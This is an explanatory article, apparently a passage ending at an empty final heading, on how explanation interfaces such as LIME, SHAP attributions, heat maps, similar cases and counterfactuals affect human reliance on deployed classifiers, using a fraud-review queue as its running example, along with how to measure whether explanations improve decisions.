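# Explanation interfaces for machine learning and how to test them in deployed services

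## Explanation interfaces, deployed classifiers and the question of trust

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, usually by computing a numerical score. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, and online shops use them to spot stolen cards. Often the output goes to a person, who sees it on a screen beside the details of the case and decides what to do. Besides the score, the screen may list the inputs that pushed it up, a few similar past cases, or a written reason. This extra material makes up the explanation interface, the part of the screen that shows a user evidence about why the model gave its output or whether to believe it.

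Organisations build such interfaces because classifiers make mistakes and a score alone does not show which outputs are wrong. They expect people to accept a score when they can see that it has a sensible basis, and to reject it otherwise. This expectation might be false, since people might skim the explanation or find it so reassuring that they check less than before.

Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of ad servers and postal-code sorting, where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown the system to be good enough. They argue that the need for explanation arises from "incompleteness", which means that the formal problem the model solves leaves out something people care about. For example, nobody can list every way in which a complex system might fail, and a lender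 may want fair decisions without being able to define fairness fully. In such cases, a person who looks at the model's reasons may still notice a bad one.

### One case through a review queue

Suppose a shopper orders a camera for $300. The merchant receives the billing and delivery addresses, the rough location of the shopper's internet connection, the browser type and the card's history. A fraud model turns these data into a score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes work with an online merchant where scores ran from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved orders scoring under 500, which made up 82.1% of transactions, and automatically rejected those scoring 617 or above, which made up another 3.2%. If the camera order scores 560, it goes to a human analyst.

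The analyst opens it, reads the same details along with the score, and then approves the order, rejects it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time.

The merchant finds out only later, if ever, whether the analyst decided correctly. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the real cardholder will dispute the charge, and the merchant will lose the camera and pay a surcharge to the card processor. If no dispute comes, the merchant can treat the order as legitimate. When the analyst rejects an order, the merchant often cannot tell whether it turned away a thief or an honest customer, because an honest customer may also go elsewhere.

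Retailers, financial firms and health-care organisations run similar queues. A model used in one of them is a deployed, or production, service because it handles real cases and its output affects real decisions. The reviewer never sees a typical case, because the thresholds have already removed the cases with the most extreme scores. A model can therefore be right about nearly every order that the shop receives and still perform only moderately well on the orders that reach the analyst. An explanation can help only with these middle-scoring cases, which the model could not settle.

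### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or attitude that the model is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what the person does with the model's advice. An analyst follows the advice when their final decision matches it and overrides the advice when their decision differs.

A score of 560 is not yet advice, of course. Before anyone can say whether the analyst followed it, someone has to fix a cut-off. If scores above 550 count as a recommendation to reject, then approving the camera order is an override. (An escalation is neither, since it puts the decision off.) With a cut-off in place, and once the true outcome is known, every approval or rejection falls into one of four cells:

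| | Person follows the model | Person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the person rejects good advice |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance: the person accepts bad advice | Appropriate reliance |

More trust tends to move people towards the left-hand column, where only one of the two cells is a good outcome. In an invented example, 100 orders pass through the middle band and the model is right about 80 of them. When the screen shows only the score, the analyst follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 80 right decisions, 70 by following the model and 10 by overriding it, the same total the merchant would have got by following the model every time.

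With a persuasive explanation added, the analyst follows 78 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. That is 96 recommendations followed, up from 80, and a questionnaire would probably show a rise in trust. But the analyst still makes 80 right decisions, so the merchant has gained nothing. With a different explanation, the analyst follows 74 of the correct recommendations and only 4 of the wrong ones. Right decisions rise to 90, even though the analyst follows the model slightly less often than at the start, 78 times instead of 80. An evaluator who looked only at trust, or at how often people follow the model, would have picked the wrong explanation.

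Questionnaires also mislead in practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite several earlier results as evidence. People's confidence in their decisions did not track how good the decisions were, and Lakkaraju and Bastani found that explanations could manipulate users into trusting a biased model.

The table sorts cases by outcome, not reasoning, so an analyst who overrides on a hunch and happens to be right lands in the same cell as one who spotted a faulty input. A single case is therefore weak evidence of anyone's judgement, and appropriate reliance should be assessed over many cases. The two kinds of error also differ in cost. If a thief gets the camera, the merchant loses the goods and the surcharge, while blocking an honest shopper loses a sale and perhaps a customer.

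### Explaining a model and justifying a prediction

Explaining why the model scored the camera order at 560 is different from establishing whether the order is fraudulent. It is easy to build a screen that does only the first but appears to do both.

Explaining a model means describing how it computes its output. For example, a fraud-detection interface might report that the distance between the billing and delivery addresses added 60 points to an order's score. Whether this is true depends on the model, not on who the shopper is. Justifying a prediction means giving reasons to believe it, such as that thieves have used the delivery address before. That can be a good reason even if the model never had the information.

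Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes explaining a credit-scoring model from justifying its decision. An explanation might tell a rejected applicant that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection. This could describe the model perfectly and still be no justification for refusing the loan, though the applicant could use it in court as evidence of age discrimination. Górski concludes that applicants should get both a technical explanation and a justification based on legal and social norms. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, report computer scientist Ed Felten's related worry that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its results fit with a legal or moral code.

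Writers on the subject do not always distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate global interpretability, knowing the patterns a model uses in general, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, and they recommend the local kind to anyone who needs "a justification for a specific decision". But a local explanation does not justify a decision if the model's reasons for it are poor.

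An accurate account of the model helps an analyst most when it exposes a bad reason for a prediction, such as a mistyped address that led to a high score. A justification helps when the analyst can check it against the facts of the case. If the analyst has no time to check, the justification may do harm, because one can often write a plausible reason for a wrong prediction as well as for a right one.

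### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most tests of interpretability amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by how closely they match real use.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality and computes it. A common choice is sparsity, by which an explanation with three inputs counts as better than one with thirty. Such tests cost little and suit immature methods, but using them assumes that someone has already shown that the property matters to human readers.

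In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Lay participants can do this, so the experimenter can recruit many more people than if the study needed trained specialists.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation by having the people who normally do a task use it on the real task. For a diagnostic system, doctors make diagnoses, and the explanation is judged by how well they diagnose. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short survey of the field, adds that the doctors' performance needs to be compared with a reasonable baseline.

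Success at the cheaper levels does not always carry over to the expensive one. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people did at forward simulation with a given explanation failed to predict whether the explanation would help them with an actual decision. This is not so surprising, since the fraud analyst does not need to guess the model's score when it is already on the screen.

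A study that uses real experts can still be unsound. Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthesiologists to judge, from records of past operations, whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the study never gave the doctors the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction may account for all of the improvement. Separating the two effects requires a score-only condition, a comparison group that sees the model's score or prediction but no explanation.

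Amarasinghe and colleagues draw partly on that objection in listing four things they think a convincing test needs. The task must be the real one, with success measured by what the organisation is trying to achieve. The data must come from the setting where the system will run and be as messy as it is there. The participants should be the people who do the job. The design must isolate what the explanation adds and include enough cases to detect it. A researcher can meet all four requirements using past cases, as their own fraud study did, and the results then don't affect any customers. A field experiment goes further by randomizing what reviewers see during live work.

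### Two open questions

How an interface should present its evidence probably depends on who is reading and for how long. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that people who must decide at a bedside need a different sort of explanation from scientists who can spend hours on a model's output, and that a user's experience with the task also matters. A fraud analyst, whose employer measures speed as well as correctness, is more like the person deciding at a bedside than the scientist.

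The second question is what a study on a production system must show before anyone can say that an explanation helps people know when to distrust the model. The study has to compare decisions made with the explanation against decisions made with the score alone, and show that people with the explanation override more of the wrong outputs without overriding too many of the right ones. A higher trust rating or a larger share of followed recommendations is not enough. In a live queue, researchers have to work out when the model was wrong from outcomes that arrive late and, for rejected orders, may never arrive.

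Both questions have practical importance under European law. The AI Act's human-oversight rule says that people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of the danger of over-relying on it ("automation bias") and override it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act also entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system (European Commission, *Article 86*).

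The oversight rule does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it gives covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, which is presumably why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the right's practical start at 2 December 2027 too. EU data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, as *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European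 consumer organisation BEUC, points out. Neither Article 14 nor Article 86 sets a test of whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions.

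## Kinds of evidence an interface can show

The analyst reviewing the camera order has a score of 560 and the details of the purchase. A designer who wants to add evidence to that screen has five main options: feature attributions, heat maps, similar past cases, counterfactuals and source documents. (The designer can also add a confidence score, or have a language model put the evidence into sentences.)

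Attributions, heat maps and counterfactuals are calculated from the model, so they provide information about it. Past cases and documents may also help establish whether a shopper is a thief, because they come from records of what happened.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. Interfaces usually show these numbers as bars, with the longest at the top.

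Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Suppose a classifier has labelled a document as being about atheism. LIME explains the label in four steps:

1. It perturbs the input, making thousands of copies of the document with different words deleted at random.
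2. It queries the model, running each copy through the classifier and recording the output.
3. It weights each copy by closeness, so that copies that keep most of the original words count for more.
4. It fits a sparse linear model, which means that it picks a few words and gives each a weight, so that adding up the weights of the words present in a copy roughly reproduces the classifier's output.

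The weights in the last step are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, x is the case, and G is the set of simple models LIME can choose from. L measures how poorly the outputs of a simple model g match those of f near x. Ribeiro and colleagues square the difference between the two outputs on each altered copy z, weight it by the closeness πₓ(z), and sum the results. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In their version for text, it is infinite if g uses more than a set number of words, which keeps the list short enough to read. "Argmin" means LIME picks the g with the smallest total of L and Ω(g).

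LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it works on any model that a program can query. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose the closeness measure and the penalty by rule of thumb, and different choices give different weights. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked which attributions would satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution must not fall. They showed that only Shapley values, which game theorists had devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members, satisfy all three conditions. Their method is called SHAP.

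Let v(S) be the model's output when it knows only the features in the set S, and let n be the total number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Suppose a fraud model uses two features, A (the billing and delivery addresses are far apart) and B (the card is new). It gives a fraud probability of 0.10 with no features, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.70 with both.

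| Order of arrival | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The starting value of 0.10, plus 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B, gives the final 0.70. Alone, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. An analyst who sees only the two bars can't tell that part of each comes from this interaction. *FINCH* (2025) notes that SHAP plots leave out interactions between features, and that when two features are highly correlated, SHAP may assign their joint influence to one of them or split it between them.

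Ten features can be ordered in over three million ways, so software usually estimates Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted linear regression, which amounts to LIME with a particular choice of weights.

### Why an attribution cannot show that a prediction is wrong

A program computes an attribution from the model and the case's inputs, so two cases with identical inputs get the same score and the same attribution. If a thief and a man buying a present for his daughter in another city place camera orders with identical data, a reviewer can't tell the orders apart from the attribution bars.

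To find the mistake, the analyst needs information that the model lacks. She may know that the shop has just started a gift promotion, or see that someone mistyped the postcode. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. If an explanation lists the ID number as a main reason, a doctor will see that something has gone wrong, because doctors know that ID numbers have nothing to do with disease.

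### Unfaithful explanations and disagreement between methods

An explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes the model. LIME's explanations can be unfaithful when the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, because no short list of weights will then fit the model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies, and that an interface could show users this measurement.

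When computed exactly, SHAP values always sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases, but readers may draw conclusions from them that don't follow. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including SHAP, whose values have this property and also meet a second condition: if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's value depends only on its own effect. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, including typical neural networks, nobody can rely on such values to do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output.

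A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect a model's output. Suppose a fraud score depends only on the price of the order and averages 0.30 over past orders. If a $300 order also scores 0.30, its price gets an attribution of zero, even though the score might jump to 0.60 at $310. An analyst who concludes from the zero that price doesn't matter for this order is mistaken. Bilodeau and colleagues found published medical studies in which near-zero Shapley values were interpreted this way. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it many times to find out.

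Different methods can also produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 said they often ran into such conflicts. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and said only the first would make the prediction trustworthy. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

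When two attribution methods disagree, often neither has made an error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as which reference the method compares the case with. For a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. If each extra dollar adds 0.001 to the score and the average order is $100, the price of a $300 camera gets +0.20. If the comparison is with other camera orders, which average $500, the same price gets −0.20. Both numbers are correct, and the disagreement is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. However, a screen that shows either number without naming the comparison is easy to misread.

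### Heat maps on images

A heat map is a feature attribution for a picture, shown as colours laid over it. LIME makes one by dividing the picture into patches of similar pixels, greying out patches at random and measuring how the output changes. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a neural network's gradients to find the regions that support a category. The gradients measure how much a small change in each of the network's internal signals would change the category's score.

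*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) uses a heat map of a circuit board that a model had rejected as defective. Yellow marks regions that strongly influenced the model, and blue marks regions that had little influence. An inspector can go straight to the yellow area and look for a missing or crooked part. The colours show where the model found something unusual, but not what it was or whether it was a defect.

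A heat map can make a wrong answer look sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why Google's Inception network had labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". Their method, LIME, highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They wrote that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even if its top answer is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That may be fair to the classifier, but someone who had to label the photograph would be more confident in the wrong label.

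People's preferences are also a poor guide to what a heat map conveys. In a study reported in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name the object in a picture when they could see only the regions an explanation had selected. With Grad-CAM they were right 91.7% of the time, the highest of the four methods, yet they chose it as the best explanation in only 15.2% of trials. However, naming the object is a different task from noticing that the model has misidentified it.

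### Similar past cases

To find similar cases, a program measures the distance between the new order and past ones, using either the raw inputs or numbers that the model computes internally. The screen then lists the nearest few with their outcomes. If four out of five similar orders ended in a dispute, the analyst has evidence about fraud itself, which an attribution can't supply. She can also check whether the five orders resemble this one.

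The distance measure determines which cases count as similar. A measure that weights price heavily may return five $300 purchases with nothing else in common. If the program measures distance using the model's internal numbers, and the model confuses gifts with thefts, the "similar" cases will also mix the two.

Five cases are also a very small sample. If 20% of orders of this kind are fraudulent, about a quarter of screens with five randomly drawn examples will show two or more frauds, which could easily alarm an analyst. Rejected orders often have no known outcome, so the program must either leave them out or show the earlier analyst's decision in place of the outcome, which passes old mistakes on to new analysts.

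### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. To find one, a program searches for the altered case x′ closest to the real case x that falls on the other side of a cut-off. For the camera order, it would minimise the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 500, since orders scoring below 500 are approved automatically. The screen might show, "If the delivery address had matched the billing address, this order would have scored 480."

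This shows the analyst which fact the outcome depends on, so she can check it. If the addresses differ only because of a typing error, she has a good reason to override a recommendation to reject. The program can confirm the 480 by running the altered order through the model, which is the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

But one order may have many counterfactuals, and the analyst sees only those that the program picks. Some describe changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger. Others change one input but not the inputs that would change with it. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) describe a screen they built to show a person's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes, with controls for age, weight and smoking. When users changed the weight, the cholesterol reading stayed the same. One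 participant saw the predicted risk go up as the weight went down. Ngai and colleagues warn that such settings may describe people unlike any in the model's training data, in which case its output can't be trusted.

Users may also take a counterfactual as advice. A model learns correlations, so a lower risk score at a lower body weight does not show that losing weight would reduce a person's risk by that amount.

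### Source documents

An interface can also show each claim beside the passage that supports it, or a link to that passage. A program finds these passages by searching the organisation's files for text relevant to the case. For the camera order, the claim might be that the delivery address appears in two earlier disputes. The analyst can open the records and check whether the flat number is the same and whether the customers complained of stolen cards rather than broken lenses.

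Documents shown with a prediction can justify it, but they may not explain the model. They can also mislead. A genuine record may not support the claim next to it, for example if the street matches but the house number doesn't. A program that searches only for signs of fraud will miss twenty deliveries to the same address that caused no trouble. A link may also reassure an analyst who never opens it. Showing the relevant passage on the screen probably helps with this, because it makes checking quicker.

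### The LIME experiments of 2016

Much of the hope that explanations would help people see when not to trust a model comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' user experiments with LIME.

One experiment used two classifiers that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was right about 94.0% of the test posts, but it relied heavily on words that only happened to be more common in one group, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers trained the second classifier after removing many of the misleading words. It was less accurate on the posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on new data.

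Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw up to six documents, and each classifier's explanation of a document showed up to six important words. The study combined two explanation methods with two ways of selecting documents, and 100 workers took part in each of the four settings. Workers were good at picking the better classifier in all four. They did best with LIME and documents that an algorithm had selected to cover the most important words without repetition. In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better when tested on web pages.

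The other well-known experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. The researchers trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. Afterwards, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

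These results understandably impressed people. Workers with no training in machine learning had found a fault that a 94% test score did not reveal, and the method could be used on any classifier. In the husky test, participants' trust in the classifier fell, as it should have.

However, both experiments were about whether to trust a model in general, while the fraud analyst has to work with the model she has and decide about one order at a time. For single predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognise them. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, whether or not the prediction was correct. Nobody tested whether a person with an explanation could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

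The comparisons were also incomplete. The husky test included no reliable classifier, so explanations that made students suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall in trust. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The test with crowd workers also lacked a group that read the documents without explanations, though Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same posts and missed the problem. The researchers had also built the snow classifier around one flaw that anyone could see in a picture. A fraud model's mistakes may have no common cause, or one that the analyst wouldn't recognise as a flaw.

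### How people read the charts

A faithful explanation doesn't help users who misread it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested how well 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, understood different explanation charts. Participants saw a model's loan recommendations with one of the charts, then answered questions about what the model would decide and which factors drove its decisions. Of the six standard charts, LIME's bar chart had the highest average score, 41.2 points, followed closely by two kinds of SHAP chart. Scores were far lower for charts that left users to infer the importance of each factor. One of these, which plots how the output changes as a single input varies, averaged 23.9.

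Even educated readers struggle with unfamiliar charts. Ngai and colleagues tested their diabetes screen on 15 people, mostly with science or engineering backgrounds. It included a waterfall chart, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended, to show how a person's risk builds up from the average. Several participants had to puzzle over it, and one thought it useless to the average person. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under EU data-protection law, one expert called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me". Truss and colleagues had 128 people rate how well they understood seven explanation charts. The SHAP "beeswarm", which packs the attributions for a whole dataset into one cloud of coloured dots, got the lowest rating. In right-to-left scripts, LIME and SHAP plots can also misalign labels and break words into separate letters, according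 to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026).

Colours carry meanings the designer may not intend. SHAP charts conventionally use red for anything that raises the output. People expect this on a fraud or diabetes screen, where a higher output is bad news. In the loan study, a higher output meant approval, and participants found red counterintuitive. Ngai and colleagues' participants also relied on red and green, and the researchers worry that someone who sees green will stop reading.

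Several participants in the diabetes study didn't know what the percentage referred to. One asked whether it meant risk over the next ten years or over a lifetime, and another didn't recognise the abbreviation "T2D". When the output contradicted their beliefs, for example when smoking made no difference to the risk, they trusted it less. Designers of explanations hope people will lose trust when the model is wrong, but people will also lose trust when their own belief is mistaken. The study had 15 participants, recruited through the researchers' personal contacts, so it can show that these reactions occur but not how common they are.

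Knowledge of AI changes what people learn from an explanation, though not always for the better. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human-resources managers in Germany a screen that ranked job applicants. Each manager then saw a second version that added either the important features, a counterfactual, or the model's general ranking criteria. Each addition raised managers' ratings of the screen on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The gains were statistically significant only among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high.

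Kalff and Simbeck also asked five factual questions about what the screen showed, and the results were much worse. The ranking criteria lowered the number of correct answers at every level of AI knowledge. Counterfactuals lowered it from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers with little knowledge and made no significant difference to the others. Only the list of important features helped, with managers with high AI knowledge going from 1.98 correct answers to 3.35. That group started unusually low, though, so chance may account for part of the gain.

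Kaufman and colleagues found that understanding a model can lower trust in it, as it should have in their study because the main model was biased. That model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. People who understood it better were more likely to see it as biased, and people who saw it as biased trusted it less. Trust rose when the researchers replaced it with a fairer model. But trust also rose slightly when they kept the biased model and added pop-up graphs, which made the chart more complicated and the bias harder to notice.

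## Measuring reliance and the value of an explanation

Suppose the online merchant tests two screens, one showing only the fraud score and one adding an explanation. A researcher can ask the analysts how much they trust the model and how confident they are in their decisions. She can also record how often they agree with the model, how often they switch to its answer after seeing it, how many decisions they get right and how long they take. Adding the explanation can improve results on some of these measures and worsen them on others, so the choice of measure may determine which screen looks better.

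### What each measure misses

Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the model in general. After a change to the screen, an analyst might start catching more of the model's mistakes but give the same trust rating as before.

Agreement with the model's advice is easy to log, but it doesn't always indicate reliance, because an analyst who rejects an order as the model advised might have rejected it anyway. To measure influence, the researcher can ask for a decision before showing the advice, then count how often people switch. However, switching is good only when the advice is right, and committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice.

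Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is closer to what the merchant wants. But it counts every mistake equally, and a fraud team may prefer to weight mistakes by the dollars lost. Decision time is hard to interpret because an analyst who speeds up may have understood the case sooner or stopped checking.

Confidence can rise without a significant gain in accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians were significantly more confident with an interpretable AI tool than without it, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), an article from the medical-data company Paicon, describes a study in which Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations separately from predictions. Explanations made clinicians more confident but had no significant effect on their trust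 in the model or their reliance on it. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them.

### A worked example

In a second invented example of a persuasive explanation, the model is again right about 80 of 100 orders, and the explanation makes the analysts follow both right and wrong advice more often. The analysts must either approve or reject each order, so overriding wrong advice always produces the right decision.

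| | Score only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 86 | 94 |
| Right decisions | 72 + 6 = 78 | 76 + 2 = 78 |
| Gap between the two rates of following | 20 points | 5 points |

The analysts agree with the model on eight more decisions, but their accuracy does not change. On either screen, they do slightly worse than if they had always followed the model, which would have given 80 right decisions.

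The last row shows how well the analysts distinguished right advice from wrong, measured as the gap between how often they followed each. Someone who follows advice at random, or always follows it, has a gap of zero, and someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong has a gap of 100 points. With the score alone, the analysts were somewhat less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Most of that difference disappeared when they also saw the explanation.

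The accuracy figure hides this because it mixes the two rates in proportions set by the model. If p is the share of cases the model gets right, h the rate of following right advice and f the rate of following wrong advice, then

accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

When the model is right 80% of the time, a rise of five percentage points in how often people follow correct advice and a rise of twenty points in how often they follow wrong advice cancel out, leaving accuracy unchanged. If the model were right 95% of the time and people followed advice at the same rates, the explanation would raise accuracy from 87% to about 91%. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the explanation would lower accuracy from 66% to 61%. The same change in behaviour would look like a success in one study and a failure in the other, so a study should report how often people follow correct advice and how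 often they follow wrong advice, as well as accuracy.

### The rational benchmark

The example also shows a problem with the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance. The analysts do worse than the model alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But with the explanation, 18 of their 22 mistakes come from following wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same contradiction in published studies. The usual definitions judge each decision by how the case turned out, but a person can act only on what she could have known at the time. If a model is right on 90% of orders of a certain kind, it is sensible to follow it on all of them, even though one in ten will turn out badly.

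Guo and colleagues treat the analyst as having to choose between two recommendations, her own first opinion and the model's advice. Her reliance level is the share of cases in which she chooses the model's advice, counting only cases where the two differ, because nobody can tell which one she relied on when they agree.

Suppose the analysts in the example first judge all 100 orders on their own and get 70 right. They agree with the model on 70 orders, 60 of them correctly, and keep those decisions. On the other 30 orders, the model is right on 20 and the analysts on 10. Always following the model would give 80 right decisions, and never following it would give 70. The better of the two, 80, is the *rational baseline*, the best anyone could do without looking at individual cases.

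Someone who does look can do better. Suppose 24 of the disputed orders come from new customers, and the model is right about 18 of them. The other six come from returning customers, and the model is right about only two, so the analysts are right about the other four. A rational decision-maker who knew these rates would follow the model for new customers and the analysts for returning ones. She would get 60 + 18 + 4 = 82 orders right, a score called the *rational benchmark*.

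The analysts get only 78 right on either screen, but for different reasons:

- With the score alone, they follow the model on 16 disputed orders. Even a rational decision-maker who was allowed to follow it exactly 16 times could get only 78 right, by choosing 16 orders from new customers. So the analysts choose well but don't follow the model often enough, and the four missing decisions are *reliance loss*.
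- With the explanation, they follow the model on 24 disputed orders, which is the rational number. They choose the wrong 24, so the four missing decisions are *discrimination loss*. The model is right in 16 of the 24, or two thirds, which is also its rate across all 30 disputed orders. The analysts could have done as well by drawing lots.

In general, let R be the benchmark, R₀ the baseline, B the person's actual performance, and Rᵐ the best performance possible at that person's reliance level. Then

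reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

The denominator is the gain that a perfect combination of person and model would achieve over the better of the two alone. Here that gain is two decisions, so a loss of four decisions is twice the possible gain and counts as 2.

The two losses need different remedies. Telling the score-only analysts how accurate the model is might persuade them to follow it more. The analysts who see the explanation already follow the model often enough, but they need something that separates the new customers from the returning ones.

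Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with a model's help, either with or without explanations. People and model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of the lost performance, most of which was discrimination loss. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in clinical research, where explanations have changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

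In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was much better at this than they were, and always following it beat nearly everything people did with its help. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also considering the human opinion. Researchers therefore can't learn much from such an experiment about when people should override a model.

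In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave an answer before seeing the advice had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure switching, because the first answer they require may itself change how much people rely on the advice.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate. If every case is a different piece of text, a program that learns from the experiment's own data can match each text to its outcome and get a perfect score, which no real decision-maker could reach. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases held back from the calculation. The method also requires data on what people would have decided alone, which a live service rarely records.

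### Potential and actual value

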